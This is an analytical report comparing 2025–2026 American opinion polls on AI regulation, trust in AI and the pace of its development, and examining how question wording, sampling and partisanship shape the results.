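Gallup's summary of the 2026 SCSP–Gallup survey gives no result for the trade-off question, so the 80% figure is best cited with its date, spring 2025. Other pollsters have asked about similar choices since then. In May 2026, for example, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between safeguards and innovation.

Gallup reported that optimism about AI's impact on the economy, productivity and jobs declined, but the summary doesn't give the size of the drop. The decline fits with the Bentley–Gallup survey a month earlier, which found more people expecting AI to reduce jobs. Expectations for jobs were already poor in 2025, when 61% of adults thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates and 12% thought the opposite. That year, 47% also expected it to destroy more businesses than it creates over ten years, and 19% expected the reverse.

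People who expect less from AI might see less reason to develop it quickly, though some might want faster development in the hope of reviving growth. It is hard to say which effect is stronger without a new result for the trade-off question.

Trust in AI stayed low and largely unchanged in 2026, while use of AI and self-rated knowledge of it rose significantly. The share of adults who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 60% to 68%. The 2025 report suggested that wider adoption might build confidence in AI over time, and the lack of a clear rise in trust in 2026 does not refute this. Trust was 23 points higher among users in 2025, so even if the share of users had grown by 10 points and every new user had become as trusting as the existing ones, overall trust would have risen by only about 2 points, which is too small a change for surveys of this size to detect reliably.

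The new edition asked about training, a concern of its sponsor, SCSP, at the time. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) came out in May from its task force on AI and the future of work, run in partnership with the AI chip maker NVIDIA. In the survey, 66% of adults supported creating on-the-job programs to teach workers AI skills. This figure isn't comparable with the 41% who supported workforce training in 2025, because Gallup described the policy differently in the two years and may also have offered different answers.

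## How the findings compare with other polls, and what they can tell lawmakers

Gallup has published answers to its trade-off question only once, but in 2026 several other pollsters asked Americans about AI rules and the speed of development. The nearest equivalent is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 80% of registered voters in a Fox News poll chose protecting the public over promoting innovation.

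Several other polls asked their questions without mentioning a tradeoff. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI should be more or less regulated, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys on whether the government has done too little or too much. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the pace of AI development by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also covers the pace of development. By contrast, most of the policy questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each option with the strongest objection to it, and the survey also compares several wordings. The institute favors stronger oversight of AI, so its choice of questions deserves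 some caution.

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP–Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults, random panel | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Adults, random phone sample | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
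| Fox News | May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, random from voter file | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% public, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more |
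| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults, random panel | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults, random panel | Same question | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 2,140 adults, random panel | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Pew | February 2026 | 5,119 adults, random panel | Same subject, with a "not sure" option | 63% too fast, 2% too slowly |

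### Differences that wording could explain

Quinnipiac and Gallup both found 9% opposed. Support was 6 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, but the share without an opinion was 6 points lower (5% against 11%), so the two results are closer than the support figures alone suggest. Quinnipiac also avoided two weaknesses in Gallup's question by leaving out data security and asking about requiring companies to meet standards, rather than "maintaining" rules that may not exist. Support was no lower with this wording, although people tend to agree when a pollster describes a single proposal.

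The Annenberg figure is lower than Gallup's 80% mainly because the question had a middle answer. In the spring, 26% said the government had done about the right amount, and those people could consistently have chosen to keep the rules in Gallup's survey. For lawmakers considering new rules, the Annenberg and YouGov results are more useful than the 80% because they show how many Americans want more regulation, somewhere between two-thirds and three-quarters.

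Support also falls when pollsters offer a moderate alternative. When the AI Policy Institute offered voluntary government review of the most capable models as the alternative to required review, instead of no regulation, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%.

The rise from 65% to 68% in the Annenberg surveys could be due to chance. The center interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which makes the comparison more precise than Gallup's yearly ones, but the interval for their average change was still −0.3 to +7.1 points, which includes zero. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would produce.

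AP-NORC and Pew found that nearly the same share of people think AI is moving "too fast", although only Pew's published results include a "not sure" answer, which 16% gave. That option seems to have led fewer people to choose "about right" or "too slowly", which together got 35% in the AP-NORC poll and 21% in Pew's. People who think AI is moving too fast appear to hold that view firmly enough not to choose "not sure" instead.

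The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question. Democrats were 9 points more likely to choose rules in Gallup's survey and 6 points more likely to put the public first in the Fox News poll. The gap was 22 points in the summer Annenberg survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Under a Republican president, that answer is also a criticism of the administration.

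The gap on speed is harder to explain this way. In late May, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC later found 76% and 54%. Republicans may have moved toward President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down. This is only a guess, because the polls used different samples, but if it is right, agreement between the parties may not last.

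Young adults' trust in businesses' use of AI has fallen, but this has not clearly increased their demand for rules. In the summer Annenberg survey, people under 30 were the age group most likely to say the government had done too little (74%). But in the Fox News poll, only 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

### Opinion after hearing both sides

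Most poll respondents answer in seconds, and many have never heard the case against regulation. To address this, the University of Maryland's 2025 survey gave respondents a briefing on AI, then arguments for and against regulation, before asking for their views. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the briefing and the arguments.

The main results are from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The figures for independents are from its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

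| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Let the government audit such AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Make companies disclose training data on request | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people or events) | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
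| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

The survey asked about specific policies, which Gallup's question did not. It also asked how convincing people found arguments for and against them. On testing AI before use, the most convincing opposing argument was that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests, which 69% found convincing. The argument about innovation convinced 60%, while the arguments in favor convinced 77% to 84%.

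Some supporters of the testing proposal were lukewarm about it. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of respondents rated it above 5. Since 79% favored it in the end, at least 9% of respondents backed a policy they considered no better than tolerable.

The survey can't measure how much the arguments changed people's minds, because it had no comparison group that answered without reading them. The Program for Public Consultation drew its sample from opt-in panels and screened out bots and inattentive respondents, but screening does not make a sample random, so the ±3-point margin of error lacks its usual basis in random sampling. Opt-in respondents' tendency to say yes might explain why majorities found both sides' arguments convincing, and it could also have inflated the final support. It is less likely to explain why the arguments for regulation did consistently better.

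Republicans supported testing slightly more than Democrats did, unlike in the Gallup, Fox News and Annenberg polls. Perhaps Republicans like these particular proposals more than regulation in general, or perhaps Republicans who join opt-in panels are unusual. The survey is good evidence that people can still support rules after hearing counterarguments, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

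### Wanting rules but doubting the government

Many people who want the government to regulate AI do not expect it to do the job well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the shares of people who have little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
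| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Republicans and Democrats switched positions on this question after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. The question therefore probably measures, in large part, confidence in the current administration rather than a settled view of whether government can regulate technology.

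Pew's survey and the first Annenberg survey took place at about the same time, and both used random samples. If 67% of adults lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 65% thought it had done too little about AI, at least 32% must have held both views. The two views can be consistent, because a person who thinks the government has neglected AI has good reason to doubt that it regulates it effectively.

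Distrust of government does not seem to reduce demand for rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Across the whole sample, neither trust in government nor political ideology was related to how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly.

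Most Americans also don't want to leave AI safety standards to companies. Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey* (2025) found that more adults trusted businesses (43%) than the federal government (31%) to act in society's best interest. But only 31% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, so businesses lose their advantage on this subject. In September 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the AI Policy Institute made likely voters choose, 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies.

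A law that relied on independent testers might suit people who distrust both. Independent experts were the most popular choice of tester in Gallup's survey, and Quinnipiac's 86% was for "independent" standards. But neither pollster asked who would appoint the experts or enforce their findings.

### Competition with China and other costs

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would help China. A Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 included that argument in its question. Swartz's (2026) *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker than that of Democrats or independents.

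More people choose speed when the question names a benefit. In the Fox News poll, 19% put innovation first, about twice the share that chose speed in Gallup's survey. In a June 2026 poll by the public relations firm Narrative Strategies, 25% of registered voters wanted the United States to move quickly "so we can lead the world and secure its benefits", while 68% wanted it to move carefully. These results are close to the previous section's rough estimate that 66% would have chosen rules and 23% speed if Gallup had mentioned China. But moving "carefully" is easier to support than "rules", so the match may be partly luck.

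Comparing separate polls is a weak way to measure the effect of wording, because the dates and samples also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies. The experiment randomly varied whether each policy aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the policy was national or international. This lets researchers separate the effect of each feature.

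People picked policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, about 56% of the time compared with 44%. These figures include pairs in which both policies had the same aim. If the features varied independently, people chose the safety policy in around 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed. This preference is clear but much smaller than the 80% to 9% split, partly because respondents had other features to consider and both options were forms of regulation. The result combines all seven countries, and the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

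In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages instead of policies in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation, so opinion can shift when people hear about a benefit they had not considered. None of these studies varied how much delay regulation would cause, so they cannot show how much people would accept.

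### How much the issue matters to voters

People can support a policy without considering it important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's results on what the government should prioritize in its approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

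That last result fits with Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), in which 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI.

AP-NORC's results only compare goals within AI policy, though, and a voter who rates them all highly may still care more about rent. In the Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they did not have to compare AI with other issues either.

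Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) measures voting preferences more directly. Five weeks before the midterm elections, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Yet 16% had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% for each of the six other issues in the poll, including the economy and health care. This suggests that many voters had not yet connected AI with their choice of party. Democrats led Republicans on handling AI by 42% to 29%. In AP-NORC's poll that month, the parties were almost level, at 23% and 21%, and 39% trusted neither.

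Local AI issues may influence votes more than national ones. The Associated Press story in Fortune describes data centers as a prominent issue in major races. Voters can also blame a data center on a particular official, which they can rarely do with "AI safety."

### Whether lawmakers should follow the polls

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that lawmakers should take public opinion seriously because rules that match what citizens want are more likely to win compliance and achieve their goals. They also argue that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and markets, is the least consistent with public preferences. Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland program, similarly concludes from his survey that people are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without it. Lawmakers may also have an electoral reason to consider public opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's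 *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky sees "real potential rewards" for either party if it can persuade the public that its approach is correct.

There is strong evidence that most Americans favor AI safety or more regulation. Fox News, university pollsters and an advocacy group all found majorities for one or the other, using both random and opt-in samples and very different questions. The majorities among Republicans were sometimes narrow, but they appeared even in the Annenberg surveys, where agreeing meant criticizing a Republican administration.

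On the other side, Swartz says that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. Polls can't settle whether that argument is right, because it is a prediction about what rules would do. A poll can only measure whether people would accept the risk, and respondents have little basis for judging how large it is.

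Supporters of the race with China can cite polls too. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports more support for guardrails than for beating China in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers with an interest in restricting AI. Both findings can be right, since most Americans want the U.S. to lead in AI and also want safety rules.

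Lawmakers vote on bills with definitions, penalties and costs. Most of the broad polls leave these out, and a campaign against a bill would emphasize its costs. The Maryland survey is the best guide here because its proposals were fairly specific and respondents heard objections to them. But it mainly covered decision-making software, deepfakes and weapons, so its results may not apply to rules for the most powerful general AI models.

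Gallup's trade-off question mentioned only "the government", so the 80% is not evidence for either side in the dispute over whether Congress should block state AI laws. When YouGov asked about a federal block, 31% supported it, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. In an AI Policy Institute poll, half of likely voters chose a compromise that would let states regulate until Congress passes its own law, while 20% wanted states to keep their powers indefinitely and 16% wanted to bar state rules altogether.

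People who oppose a block on state laws may still want the federal government to lead. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were not sure. These answers are compatible with letting states act until Congress does, but they give little support to a permanent system of separate state rules, or to a federal ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.
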